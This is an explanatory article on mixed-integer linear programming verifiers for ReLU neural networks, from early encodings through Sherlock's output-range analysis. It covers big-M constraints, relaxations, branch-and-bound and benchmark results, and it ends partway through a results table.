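# MILP-based neural network verifiers from Sherlock and MIPVerify to Venus

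## What these tools decide, and how a solver decides it

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing cannot settle this, because even a small region around a single image holds far too many inputs to check one by one. Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups rewrote the network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, and left most of the work to an existing commercial solver. Sherlock, MIPVerify and Venus all work this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists α,β-CROWN as the winner of that year's contest between verifiers, and this tool still uses a MILP formulation for smaller networks.

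These tools verify ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to get z, and outputs max(z, 0). This function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive values unchanged. A neuron is active when its z is above 0 and inactive when its z is below 0. In a classifier, the last layer holds one score for each label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

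### Two questions about a network

One question these tools decide is whether a property holds for all inputs in a region. A verification query of this kind consists of a network, a region bounded by linear constraints, and a property that can be expressed as linear inequalities on the outputs. For image classifiers, the usual property is robustness, which means that the correct label keeps the highest score throughout the region. The region then contains every image that differs from a given test image by at most ε, the perturbation radius, in each pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. An input in the region that violates the property is a counterexample, also called an adversarial example when the property is robustness. Most robustness experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour images.

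The other question is what range an output can take. Dutta, Jha and colleagues introduced Sherlock in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* to find an interval that contains every output the network can produce over the input region and extends past the true minimum and maximum by no more than a chosen tolerance. They were mainly concerned with networks that control machines, where an output beyond its limits might lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rating.

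*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) reduces the first question to the second by adding a final layer to the network that computes the margin by which the property holds. For robustness, this margin is the correct label's score minus a rival's score. If the smallest margin over the region is positive, the property holds everywhere in the region, and if it is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample. A method that can minimise one output of a network can therefore answer both questions.

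Given enough time and exact arithmetic, a complete verifier answers every query with a proof or a counterexample. Incomplete verifiers reason about a set larger than the set of outputs the network can produce. They can prove robustness for some images, but a failure to prove it may only mean that the set was too large. In practice, complete verifiers can fall short of their guarantee because solvers work with rounded numbers and accept tiny violations of the constraints, and because users set a time limit. A query that reaches the limit without a proof or a counterexample is a timeout. In Ladner and colleagues' competition, each instance consists of a property, a network and a timeout, and a tool that runs out of time scores nothing for that instance.

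### From a ReLU to linear constraints

Everything in such a network is linear except the ReLUs. Without them, a solver could find the minimum margin efficiently by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and no whole-number variables. The remaining task is therefore to express max(z, 0) with linear constraints.

To do so, a tool first needs pre-activation bounds, two numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every allowed input of the network. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges from layer to layer. For the lower bound on z, it multiplies each positive weight by the lowest value of the neuron it comes from and each negative weight by the highest value, then adds the results and the constant. The upper bound swaps highest and lowest. The ReLU then replaces any negative end of the range with 0. The bounds are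 always valid but often wider than necessary, because the method treats the neurons of a layer as if they varied independently. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) attributes large over-approximations to this loss of dependencies. The error tends to build up in deeper layers. MIPVerify therefore does extra computation to tighten the bounds before the main solve.

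The bounds divide the neurons into stable and unstable ones. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive for every allowed input, and its output y is exactly 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always active and y = z. In both cases the neuron is stable, and it needs no 0/1 variable because a single linear equation describes its output. A neuron with l < 0 < u is unstable, meaning that the bounds allow it to be active for some inputs and inactive for others.

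For an unstable neuron, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the paper behind MIPVerify, introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, where 1 means active, and impose four inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z. Together with y ≥ z, this gives y = z, and y ≥ 0 then restricts this case to inputs with z ≥ 0. The third inequality becomes y ≤ u, which excludes nothing because z never exceeds u. If a = 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0. Together with y ≥ 0, this gives y = 0, and y ≥ z then restricts this case to z ≤ 0. The last inequality becomes y ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing because z is never less than l. At z = 0, both values of a are allowed and both give y = 0. The four inequalities therefore reproduce the ReLU exactly.

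Optimisers call this a big-M encoding, after the large constant M that traditionally switches a constraint off when its 0/1 variable takes a particular value. Several early encodings of neural networks, including Sherlock's, used a single M instead of separate values for l and u. This is also exact if M is large enough, but separate values help the solver run faster.

### Relaxing and branching

With k unstable neurons there are 2ᵏ ways to set the 0/1 variables, and each setting leaves an ordinary linear program. Trying them all is impractical beyond a few dozen unstable neurons. Solving MILPs is NP-hard, and the best known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, but good solvers usually need to examine only a tiny fraction of the combinations. The tools in this field mostly ran on two commercial solvers, Gurobi and IBM's CPLEX. Both are general-purpose and treat a 0/1 variable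 for whether a neuron is active the same way as one for whether a company should build a warehouse.

The solver first lets every 0/1 variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MILP into a linear program called its LP relaxation. The relaxation keeps every solution of the MILP and adds some that violate the 0/1 constraints, so its minimum is at most the true minimum. If the relaxation's minimum margin is positive, the property is proven and the solver doesn't need to search.

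How far the relaxation strays from the truth depends on l and u. For a given z, the limit y ≤ u·a rises with a while the limit y ≤ z − l(1 − a) falls with it. The two meet at a = (z − l)/(u − l), and there y can be as large as

u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is a line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, it encloses a triangle whose two lower edges are the real ReLU. The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the relaxed output can reach −u·l/(u − l) although the real output is 0. Tighter bounds shrink the triangle, and using a single M in place of both −l and u enlarges it.

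If the relaxation does not settle the question, the solver begins a search called branch-and-bound, which Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* describes. The solver picks a variable that came out fractional, say a = 0.6, and creates two subproblems, one with a = 0 and one with a = 1. It solves the relaxation of each and branches again where necessary, forming a tree of subproblems. It can abandon a branch if the relaxation has no solution. It can also stop if the relaxation's solution has whole numbers wherever the MILP requires them, because that is then a solution to the MILP, which the solver keeps if it is the best so far. Finally, it can abandon a branch if the relaxation's minimum is no better than the best MILP solution found so far, since nothing further down the branch could improve on it.

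The solver therefore keeps two limits on the true minimum throughout the search. The best real solution found so far is the upper limit, and the lowest relaxed minimum among the open branches is the lower limit. The search for an exact minimum ends when the two limits are equal. A yes-or-no query can end sooner because, as Bunel and colleagues note, one real solution with a negative margin is already a counterexample, and the solver can immediately discard any branch whose lower limit is above 0.

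Solvers also add cuts, which are extra linear constraints that remove fractional solutions without removing any whole-number solution. IBM's *Branch and cut in CPLEX* gives the example of 20x + 25y + 30z ≤ 40, where x, y and z are each 0 or 1. Setting any two variables to 1 would push the left side above 40, so the solver may add x + y + z ≤ 1. This cut excludes the fractional solution x = 0, y = 0.4, z = 1, which the original constraint allowed. Solvers derive general cuts like this one from the arithmetic of the constraints, and Venus later added cuts derived from the structure of the network.

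### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network is enough to see all of this at work. It has two inputs, x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1),

and one output, y = h1 − h2. (From here on y is the output of the network, and h1 and h2 are the outputs of the neurons.) The query is whether y ≥ −0.1 for every allowed input.

Interval arithmetic puts x1 + x2 between −1 and 2, and x2 − x1 between −2 and 1. These ranges are exact because the two inputs vary independently. Both contain negative and positive values, so both neurons are unstable. After the ReLU, h1 lies between 0 and 2 and h2 between 0 and 1, which gives y a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1. No input brings y near this bound. Reaching it would require h1 = 0 and h2 = 1 at the same time, but h2 is 1 only at x1 = 0, x2 = 1, where h1 is also 1. Interval arithmetic misses this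 because it treats the two neurons as independent. Since its bound of −1 is below −0.1, the query remains undecided.

With the bounds filled in, the encoding reads:

- h1 ≥ 0, h1 ≥ x1 + x2, h1 ≤ 2·a1, h1 ≤ x1 + x2 + (1 − a1)
- h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x2 − x1, h2 ≤ a2, h2 ≤ x2 − x1 + 2(1 − a2)

Minimising y in the LP relaxation means making h1 as small and h2 as large as the constraints permit. The upper line of its triangle limits h2 to at most (x2 − x1 + 2)/3. The minimum of y is −2/3, at x1 = x2 = 0, with h1 = 0, h2 = 2/3 and a2 = 2/3. The real network has h2 = 0 at this input, so the whole shortfall is the height of the triangle there. This bound is tighter than the −1 from interval arithmetic, but not tight enough to prove y ≥ −0.1. With a single constant M = 2 for h2, the upper line becomes (x2 − x1 + 2)/2 and the relaxed minimum drops back to −1.

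Since a2 came out fractional, the solver branches on it. With a2 = 0, the constraints force h2 = 0, so y = h1, which is never negative. With a2 = 1, they force h2 = x2 − x1. Because h1 is at least x1 + x2, the output y is at least 2·x1, which is also never negative. Both branches have a relaxed minimum of 0, and the real network outputs 0 at x1 = x2 = 0. The true minimum is therefore 0, and the property holds. The search solved three linear programs and never fixed a1.

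A smaller region would have made even this unnecessary. If x2 could range only over [−1, 0], then x2 − x1 could not be positive, h2 would be stable and inactive, and interval arithmetic alone would give y ≥ 0. In large networks, a smaller perturbation radius also leaves fewer unstable neurons, so the solver has less to search.

### How a timeout becomes a gap in adversarial error

Suppose the solver had run out of time on the small network after the first relaxation. Running the network on x1 = x2 = 0 shows that the minimum is at most 0, and the relaxation shows that it is at least −2/3. The threshold of −0.1 lies between these bounds, so the solver has neither a proof nor a counterexample, even though the property is true.

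The usual summary of a classifier's robustness is its adversarial error, the share of test images that it misclassifies or that some perturbation within the radius can make it misclassify. The share of images that are misclassified or have a known counterexample is a lower bound on this error, and the share without a proof of robustness is an upper bound. An image that times out counts toward only the upper bound, so the gap between the bounds is the fraction of images that timed out. If there are no timeouts, the bounds coincide and the tool has computed the adversarial error exactly at that radius.

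Tjeng and colleagues report a case in which the gap between the bounds is large. They tested an MNIST classifier with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons at a radius of 0.1, giving the solver 1,200 seconds per image. The lower bound on adversarial error was 14.36% and the upper bound was 30.81%. The difference of 16.45 percentage points is the share of images on which the solver timed out. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,436 had a known failure, 6,919 were proved robust, and 1,645 were left undecided. The true adversarial error could be close to the lower bound or about twice as high, and narrowing the range would require more solver time or a better method.

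Programs that need less computation can also supply such bounds. An attack, which follows the network's gradients to look for adversarial examples, can raise the lower bound but cannot prove an image safe. An incomplete verifier can lower the upper bound but leaves some robust images without a proof however long it runs. A complete verifier can close the remaining gap from both sides, given enough time. How long it takes depends heavily on how many unstable neurons the encoding leaves for the solver.

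## The first direct encodings, 2016 to 2017

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) was a forerunner of the MILP tools that used only linear programs, with no 0/1 variables. Bastani and colleagues wanted to measure how far an image is from its nearest adversarial example, where distance means the largest change to any one pixel. They considered the exact problem intractable because a solver would have to choose whether each neuron is active or inactive, so they solved a restricted version.

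They run the network on the image, note which neurons are active, and keep only the matching alternative for each neuron. This leaves a linear program over the inputs that activate the same neurons as the image. The network is linear on this set, so a solver can find the closest input with a different label without branching. The method examines only one of the on/off settings that a branch-and-bound search might have to consider, and only one rival label, the one with the second-highest score.

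An adversarial example found this way is real, but a closer one may lie just outside the linear piece. The measured distance is therefore only an upper bound on the true distance, and a failed search does not prove that the image has no adversarial example nearby. But the method is fast. Bastani and colleagues first solve the program with its equations alone, then add whichever inequalities the solution violates and solve again. On LeNet, a convolutional MNIST network, this cut the time per image from more than two minutes to about 1.5 seconds.

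At a radius of 20 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, or about 0.078, the linear program found adversarial examples for 7.15% of the MNIST test images. An earlier attack based on numerical optimisation had found them for only 1.32%. Further training on that attack's examples reduced its figure to 0.99%, but the linear program still found adversarial examples for 6.97% of images, so the network had mostly learned to resist one particular attack. On a 23-layer CIFAR-10 network, the linear program found them for 61.5% of images, taking 10 to 15 seconds per image. All of these percentages are lower bounds.

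### Three questions for a MILP solver

In 2017, three groups kept both the active and inactive cases of every ReLU and left the choice to a MILP solver. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, asked whether any input in one set can produce any output in another, with both sets defined by linear constraints. Their MILP combines these constraints with those of the network and has no objective function. To verify a property, the user defines the output set as the outputs that would violate it. Any solution is then a counterexample, and the property holds if the solver proves that there is no solution.

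Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how much perturbation a class can tolerate over all the inputs that belong to it, not just around one test image. They used a solver to minimise the perturbation's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all inputs. The original input must belong to the class with a probability at least α times that of any other class, where α is chosen in advance. The perturbation must make at least two other classes as likely as the original one. Classifiers compute these probabilities with softmax, an exponential function that a MILP cannot express, but a probability ratio of α corresponds to a difference of ln α between the scores, which is a linear condition. The original and the perturbed input are both unknown, so the MILP has to encode the network twice, once for each input.

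Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, looked for the smallest change to a given image, again in the L1 norm, that makes the network choose a prescribed wrong digit, such as 5 for a 0 or 1 for a 6. The wrong digit's score also had to be at least 20% higher than every other score. In their timed experiments, they set no limit on how much a pixel could change, so the search covered the whole space of possible images, while a robustness query with a small ε covers only a tiny part of it.

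### One constant or two

The three groups chose the constants in their big-M encodings differently. Lomuscio and Maganti replaced both u and −l with a single M, used the same M for every neuron, and required only that it be "sufficiently large". Akintunde and colleagues developed this line of work into the verifier NSVerify in 2018, and Venus was later compared with it.

NSVerify's guarantee depends on M being large enough. If a = 1, the constraints force y = z and y ≤ M, which excludes any input that takes z above M. If a = 0, they force y = 0 and z ≥ −M, which excludes any input that takes z below −M. If M is too small, the solver searches only part of the region and may report that there is no solution when a counterexample exists, which would be a false proof. Any counterexample it does find is still real.

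This can happen in the earlier network with two hidden neurons. At x1 = x2 = 1, its first neuron receives 2 and the network outputs 2. With M = 1, the constraints exclude this input and cap the output at 1, so a solver would wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 1.5. NSVerify is therefore complete only if M is at least |z| for every z that can occur in the region. Valid pre-activation bounds provide such an M.

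Lomuscio and Maganti also try to prevent the false proofs that rounding could produce. They loosen the constraints linking one layer to the next by small non-negative amounts and have the solver minimise the sum of these amounts. They accept a solution if the sum is at most 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ when the inputs are themselves 0/1 variables. This makes the solver less likely to report a reachable output as unreachable because of a rounding error. It does not prove that all rounding errors stay within the allowance, and it can admit solutions that the network does not exactly reproduce. A user can check for such solutions by running the network on the input found.

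A very large M avoids the false proofs described above but weakens the LP relaxation. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a separate M for each neuron, large enough to cover both the lowest and the highest value of z. The relaxation is still looser than necessary when the range is lopsided. If z runs from −10 to 1, M has to be 10, and the relaxed output at z = 0 can reach M/2 = 5. With M = 10,000, it can reach 5,000. With separate constants l = −10 and u = 1, it can reach only 10/11, or about 0.91. Tjeng and colleagues later measured how much solving time a symmetric M adds.

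Fischetti and Jo use separate constants. They write z as y − s, where y is the neuron's output and s is the size of z when z is negative. Both must be at least 0, and at most one may be above 0. They enforce this with two if-then rules, known as indicator constraints: if a = 1 then s = 0, and if a = 0 then y = 0. The solver can convert these into y ≤ u·a and s ≤ −l(1 − a). Substituting y − z for s in the second gives y ≤ z − l(1 − a), so the encoding is the same as the one Tjeng and colleagues use.

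### Bounds from intervals or from a MILP per neuron

How tight the separate constants are depends on the bounds used to compute them. Cheng and colleagues first compute bounds with interval arithmetic, which also lets them drop the 0/1 variable of every stable neuron. They then tighten the bounds by solving a small MILP for each neuron. Each MILP covers only a fixed number of preceding layers, for example two, and accounts for dependencies between neurons in those layers that interval arithmetic ignores.

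Fischetti and Jo compute each neuron's bounds with a MILP that includes all the layers back to the input. They work through the network layer by layer, and for each neuron they remove the other neurons in its layer and everything in later layers. They then solve the remaining MILP twice, maximising y to get u and maximising s to get −l. Each MILP uses the tightened bounds from the layers before it. The neurons within a layer do not depend on each other's bounds, so several computers can process them in parallel.

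Suppose the output h1 − h2 of the network with two hidden neurons were the input z of a third hidden neuron. Interval arithmetic gives z a lower bound of −1, which would leave the third neuron unstable, but a MILP finds the true minimum of 0, which makes it stable.

The disadvantage is that every neuron requires two MILPs, and those for the deepest neurons are almost as large as the main problem. Fischetti and Jo gave the solver five minutes for each MILP, and it ran out of time only a few times, on their largest networks. In those cases they used the solver's optimistic estimate, which is set by the branches still open and is a valid bound even if the search is unfinished. Cheng and colleagues warn that their own small MILPs give correct bounds only if the solver finishes, but using the optimistic estimate removes that condition.

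Fischetti and Jo put no limit on the perturbation, so their bounds hold for every possible image. They could compute the bounds once per network, save them in a file and reuse them. A verifier that searches only a small region around an image can obtain much narrower bounds, but it has to recompute them for each image.

### What the solvers decided on MNIST

Fischetti and Jo tested five MNIST networks with test accuracies between 93% and 96%. They ran CPLEX 12.7 on a four-core notebook, with 100 runs per network and a limit of 300 seconds per run. In the table, "basic" means that they let CPLEX set the constants, and "tightened" means that they supplied the precomputed bounds. A run counts as solved if CPLEX proved that no smaller change to the image would work.

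| Neurons per hidden layer | Total | Solved, basic | Solved, tightened | Mean time, basic | Mean time, tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 s | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 100% | 48.2 s | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 100% | 158.5 s | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 98% | 263.0 s | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 67% | 290.9 s | 171.1 s |

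The means count each timeout as 300 seconds, so they understate the basic model's solving time on the larger networks. But they also exclude the time CPLEX spent computing the tightened bounds beforehand. Even with those bounds, CPLEX did not finish a third of the runs on the 70-neuron network. Networks with 104 and 186 hidden neurons took an hour or more.

Cheng and colleagues set CPLEX 12.7 a simpler task on MNIST. For one image at a time, they asked whether a harmful perturbation below a given size exists. One network had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the other four. Their size limits ranged from 0.025 to 0.1. They define size as the sum of the changes to all pixels, so these limits are not comparable with the per-pixel radii used in later work. The solver had 12 threads on a cloud machine and one hour per query. Out of ten queries for each network, it decided the following numbers:

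| How they chose M | 100 hidden neurons | 200 hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 for every neuron | 9 | 3 |
| Interval arithmetic | 9 | 4 |
| Small MILPs and branching order | 10 | 8 |

The last row combines the small MILPs with an instruction to branch first on neurons in early layers, since these influence all the later ones.

Interval arithmetic helped surprisingly little. Of the cases where CPLEX needed more than a minute to prove robustness with M = 10,000, it also finished five with the interval bounds, and the interval bounds made it slower on four of those. This is likely because CPLEX was already computing similar bounds. Fischetti and Jo point out that modern MILP solvers derive their own bounds by propagating the input limits through the constraints.

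The small MILPs helped much more with proofs. In the same five cases, solving times dropped from 146–517 seconds to 35–69 seconds, and CPLEX completed five further proofs that had timed out under both other methods. But when a counterexample existed, the extra computation made every query slower, taking one from 0.3 to 328 seconds and another from 261 to 3,198. A solver can find a counterexample early even with poor bounds, but it has to rule out every branch to complete a proof.

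Cheng and colleagues describe the overall speedup over plain encodings as about two orders of magnitude. In the MNIST runs that both encodings finished, the speedup was at most 14 times. In one of the runs where the plain encoding timed out after an hour, the improved one took 54 seconds, which implies a speedup of at least 66 times.

They computed the resilience of a whole class only for small control networks, not for MNIST. The hardest of these, a highway-driving controller with 60 inputs and 70 hidden neurons, took 2,247 seconds with the search split 360 ways. For some networks they also had to set α high, so the result covers only inputs that the network classifies with high confidence.

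Lomuscio and Maganti present their MNIST experiment only as a test of scale, and it does not measure robustness. They took a convolutional network and kept only its last part, which has 4,608 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. They then picked an output they knew to be reachable and used Gurobi 7.0 to search for an input that produces it. The query had no perturbation radius, and because the inputs are intermediate values inside the original network, a solution need not correspond to any image. Gurobi found a solution in 8.54 seconds according to their results table, or just over 2 seconds according to their text.

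### How far the approach seemed to scale

Their stronger results are for controllers. One network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons balanced a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. Gurobi proved that the network satisfies three specifications of how strongly it should favor one push over the other. For a fourth, which covered a wider range of pole angles, Gurobi found a state near the left end of the track in which the network pushes the cart the wrong way. Each of these four queries took less than a second. The slowest controller query, on a simulated two-link robot called the acrobot, had 192 binary variables and took 47 seconds.

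Lomuscio and Maganti concluded that the method works for networks of significant size. They noted that their encoding handled more than 500 ReLUs "with ease", while earlier comparisons between linear programming and Reluplex, a specialised verifier built on logical constraint solving, had stopped at 300. They based this claim on a text classifier with 512 hidden neurons. They had fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and knew in advance that a solution existed. Gurobi found one in about 40 seconds.

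Fischetti and Jo warned that indicator constraints tended to produce problems that were very hard for solvers of the time. For larger networks, they recommended heuristics, which do not prove that a solution is the best possible. Cheng and colleagues called their work "only a first tiny step" and expected gains from solving strategies designed for neural networks.

These opinions differ largely because the groups gave the solvers very different tasks. Finding one solution that is known to exist can be easy with 500 neurons, while proving a solution optimal over all possible images was already hard with 70. It is therefore hard to predict how long a query will take from the number of hidden neurons without also knowing the size of the region and whether the answer requires a proof. None of the three groups determined the adversarial error of a network over the MNIST test set.

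Bunel and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experimental comparison of the competing methods, and released a set of benchmark problems for it. Their MILP baseline, MIPplanet, outperformed the newer MILP algorithm of Tjeng and colleagues on 78 of 100 properties in a direct test reported in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019). The two differed mainly in how they computed the bounds on intermediate neurons.

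## Sherlock: bounding a network's output, 2017 to 2019

Lomuscio and Maganti, Cheng and colleagues, and Fischetti and Jo all gave the whole main problem to the MILP solver. Sherlock, the tool described by Dutta, Jha and colleagues in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), instead uses fast linear programs to move toward a network's highest output and calls the MILP solver only to check whether a higher output exists. The preprint appeared in September 2017, and a revised version with a nearly identical title followed in 2018. The two versions differ in their solver calls, tolerances and test networks.

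### The range problem

The range problem starts from a network F with one output, a set P of allowed inputs and a tolerance δ > 0. P is a polyhedron, which means that a list of linear inequalities defines it, and it must be closed and bounded so that F has a maximum and a minimum on it. A solution is an interval [ℓ, u] that satisfies two conditions:

- ℓ ≤ F(x) ≤ u for every x in P
- u ≤ max F + δ and ℓ ≥ min F − δ

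Without the tolerance, an interval from minus a million to a million would usually be a valid answer. If a network has several outputs, Sherlock bounds each one separately.

A single MILP that maximises the output would give u directly, but Dutta and colleagues considered this too expensive in practice. Sherlock finds u in a loop instead:

1. Pick an input in P and compute the network's output there.
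2. Climb from this input by local search until the output stops rising. Call the value reached û.
3. Use Gurobi to search all of P for an input whose output is at least û + δ.
4. If Gurobi finds one, go back to step 2 and climb from there. If Gurobi proves that there is none, stop and return u = û + δ.

The lower end ℓ comes from the same loop with descent in place of ascent.

The climb moves through linear pieces like the one Bastani and colleagues searched. Each piece is a polyhedron of inputs that activate the same neurons, and the gradient of the output is constant on it. Sherlock computes this gradient while it evaluates the network, by multiplying the layers' weight matrices with the rows for inactive neurons set to zero. It then solves a linear program to find the point with the highest output in the part of the polyhedron inside P.

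Sherlock uses a linear program to find the best point of the current piece, so unlike ordinary gradient ascent, it needs no rule for how far to move at each step. Bastani and colleagues stopped after one piece, but Sherlock continues to the next. The best point usually lies on the boundary of the current piece, so the 2018 version shifts it slightly at random to get the gradient of a neighbouring piece. The search ends when the gain or the step becomes too small, or after a preset number of steps.

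Local search alone can stop at a local maximum, a point higher than everything near it but not the highest in P. The Gurobi query in step 3 covers this case because it searches every piece at once. The query is also easier than a full maximisation because it only has to find an input whose output exceeds û by at least δ.

### Why the result is within δ

Let u* be the true maximum of F on P. The loop stops only when Gurobi has proved that no input in P reaches û + δ, so u* < û + δ = u. But û is the network's output at an actual input in P, so û ≤ u*, and adding δ to both sides gives u ≤ u* + δ. Therefore

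u* < u ≤ u* + δ.

The loop must also end, because local search never lowers the output and every successful query raises it by at least δ. If the first input has output u₀, at most (u* − u₀)/δ queries can succeed, and the first failed query ends the loop.

This proof assumes that Gurobi's answers are correct and that the MILP represents the network exactly. Like NSVerify, Sherlock uses a single M for all neurons, and this M must be large enough. Dutta and colleagues derive M from the size of the weights and a box containing P.

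The network with two hidden neurons illustrates the loop. Its output is y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1), with x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [−1, 1]. Suppose δ = 0.001 and the first input is (0.2, 0.5). The neurons receive 0.7 and 0.3, so both are active and y = 0.4. Wherever both are active, y = (x1 + x2) − (x2 − x1) = 2·x1. The linear program therefore maximizes x1 and reaches (1, 1), where y = 2.

Gurobi now checks whether any input gives y ≥ 2.001. With M = 2, the smallest valid constant here, the LP relaxation already limits y to at most 2, because the first neuron's output cannot exceed 2 and the second neuron's output cannot be negative. The query is therefore infeasible, and Sherlock returns u = 2.001. The bound on the number of successful queries was (2 − 0.4)/0.001 = 1,600, but none was needed.

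The lower end takes more work. Descending from the same input reaches x1 = 0 and y = 0, the true minimum. To confirm it, Gurobi must show that no input gives y ≤ −0.001. The same relaxation, with M = 2, allows y to go as low as −1, so the solver must branch before it can rule out such an input. Sherlock then returns the interval [−0.001, 2.001], while the true range is [0, 2].

A worse first input would have left more work for the solver. At (0.2, −0.5) both neurons are inactive, y is 0 and the gradient is zero, so local search cannot move. Gurobi must then find an input with y ≥ 0.001. If it returns (0.6, −0.5), where y = 0.1 and only the first neuron is active, solving the next linear program again leads to (1, 1).

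### What changed in 2018

In the preprint, each query is a MILP with the constraint y ≥ û + δ and no objective. In the 2018 version, Dutta and colleagues set up a single MILP that maximises y, and Gurobi stops as soon as it finds a solution at or above a given threshold or proves that none exists. Gurobi keeps its search tree between calls, so a later call can resume the search.

Local search can speed up branch-and-bound because a good solution found early lets the solver abandon many branches. Gurobi has general methods for finding such solutions, but they don't use the fact that the constraints describe a continuous function whose gradient is easy to compute.

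Whether this saves time depends on how many branches it removes. Let N₁ be the number of subproblems that plain Gurobi solves, N₂ the number that it solves with Sherlock's help, and K the number of local searches. If each relaxation takes time T_LP and each local search takes T_loc, Sherlock is faster when

N₁·T_LP > N₂·T_LP + K·T_loc.

Dutta and colleagues could not predict N₂ because a new solution also changes where the solver branches later, so they relied on experiments.

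The 2018 paper also extends the encoding to the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh. It divides the curve into segments, approximates each by a straight line, and adds an error band wide enough to contain the curve. Each segment has a 0/1 variable, and exactly one of these variables must be 1. The resulting interval still contains every output of the network, but the error bands can make it extend beyond the true range by more than δ. The tool supported only ReLU networks at the time.

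### Random networks and the comparison with Reluplex

The preprint's largest experiment uses networks with random weights. Dutta and colleagues varied the number of inputs, the size of the network and the share of weights that were not zero, and generated 100 networks for each combination. Non-zero weights and inputs both ranged from −1 to 1. Sherlock used δ = 0.001, and every run had a limit of 20 minutes on a 23-core workstation. These are eleven of their fourteen combinations:

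| Inputs | Hidden layers × neurons | Non-zero weights | Solved by Sherlock | Solved by Reluplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10 | 50% | 100 | 66 |
| 4 | 5 × 10 | 50% | 100 | 53 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 5% | 100 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 20% | 100 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 50% | 64 | 12 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 80% | 44 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 × 10 | 95% | 40 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 5% | 99 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 20% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 × 50 | 40% | 8 | 0 |
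| 10 | 5 × 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Density mattered as much as size. Among networks with 250 hidden neurons, Sherlock solved 99 when 5% of the weights were non-zero, but none when half were. Dutta and colleagues write that Sherlock seems to scale consistently to random dense networks with up to 100 neurons. This is generous, since it failed on more than half of the 80-neuron networks at the two highest densities.

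The number of iterations stayed far below the upper bound in the proof. The averages for the combinations ranged from 2 to 24, although one network with 50 hidden neurons needed 407 iterations.

The comparison with Reluplex is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Reluplex answers yes-or-no queries and does not compute ranges, so Dutta and colleagues wrapped it in a bisection that queried it with smaller and smaller intervals. They gave it an easier tolerance of 0.01, but it still had to answer many queries for each network. They also used a proof-of-concept implementation, and many of its runs ended in an error before the time limit, so a low count for Reluplex is partly due to software faults. Reluplex solved twelve of the 80-neuron networks with half their weights non-zero, including eight that Sherlock did not solve.

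Sherlock did much better on trained networks. Dutta and colleagues trained six networks to imitate known functions of two inputs and computed the output range of each. Sherlock took just under ten minutes on a laptop for the largest, which had six layers of 250 neurons, 1,500 in all. Reluplex, again with bisection, finished only the two smallest within an hour. Trained networks may be easier than random ones, but these also had two inputs instead of ten, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

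In 2018, Dutta and colleagues dropped the bisection and used Reluplex only to confirm the range that Sherlock had found. For a trained network with one layer of 200 neurons, Reluplex had needed 14 minutes with bisection and now needed less than two. For two networks with 500 neurons, it had timed out after an hour and now took 16 and 12 minutes. The computers differed and the networks may have differed too, but the size of the change suggests that bisection accounted for much of the earlier gap. In the new test, Reluplex confirmed 6 of the 16 ranges, taking longer than Sherlock or plain Gurobi had taken to compute them, and stopped with an internal error on the other 10.

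### Sherlock against plain Gurobi

The 2018 paper also tests whether local search helps at all, by comparing Sherlock with Gurobi solving the whole MILP on its own. The networks N0 to N4 imitate known functions of two inputs. N5 to N15 come from control systems. Each of them chains a network that models a machine with a network that controls it, over several time steps, which explains their depth. The tolerance was now 0.05. Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, in *Sherlock*, a later survey of the tool and its uses, reprint the results:

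| Network | Layers | Neurons | Sherlock, 23 cores | Gurobi, 23 cores | Sherlock, 1 core | Gurobi, 1 core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N0 | 1 | 100 | 1 s | 2.3 s | 0.4 s | 0.3 s |
| N1 | 1 | 200 | 2.2 s | 3.6 s | 0.9 s | 0.8 s |
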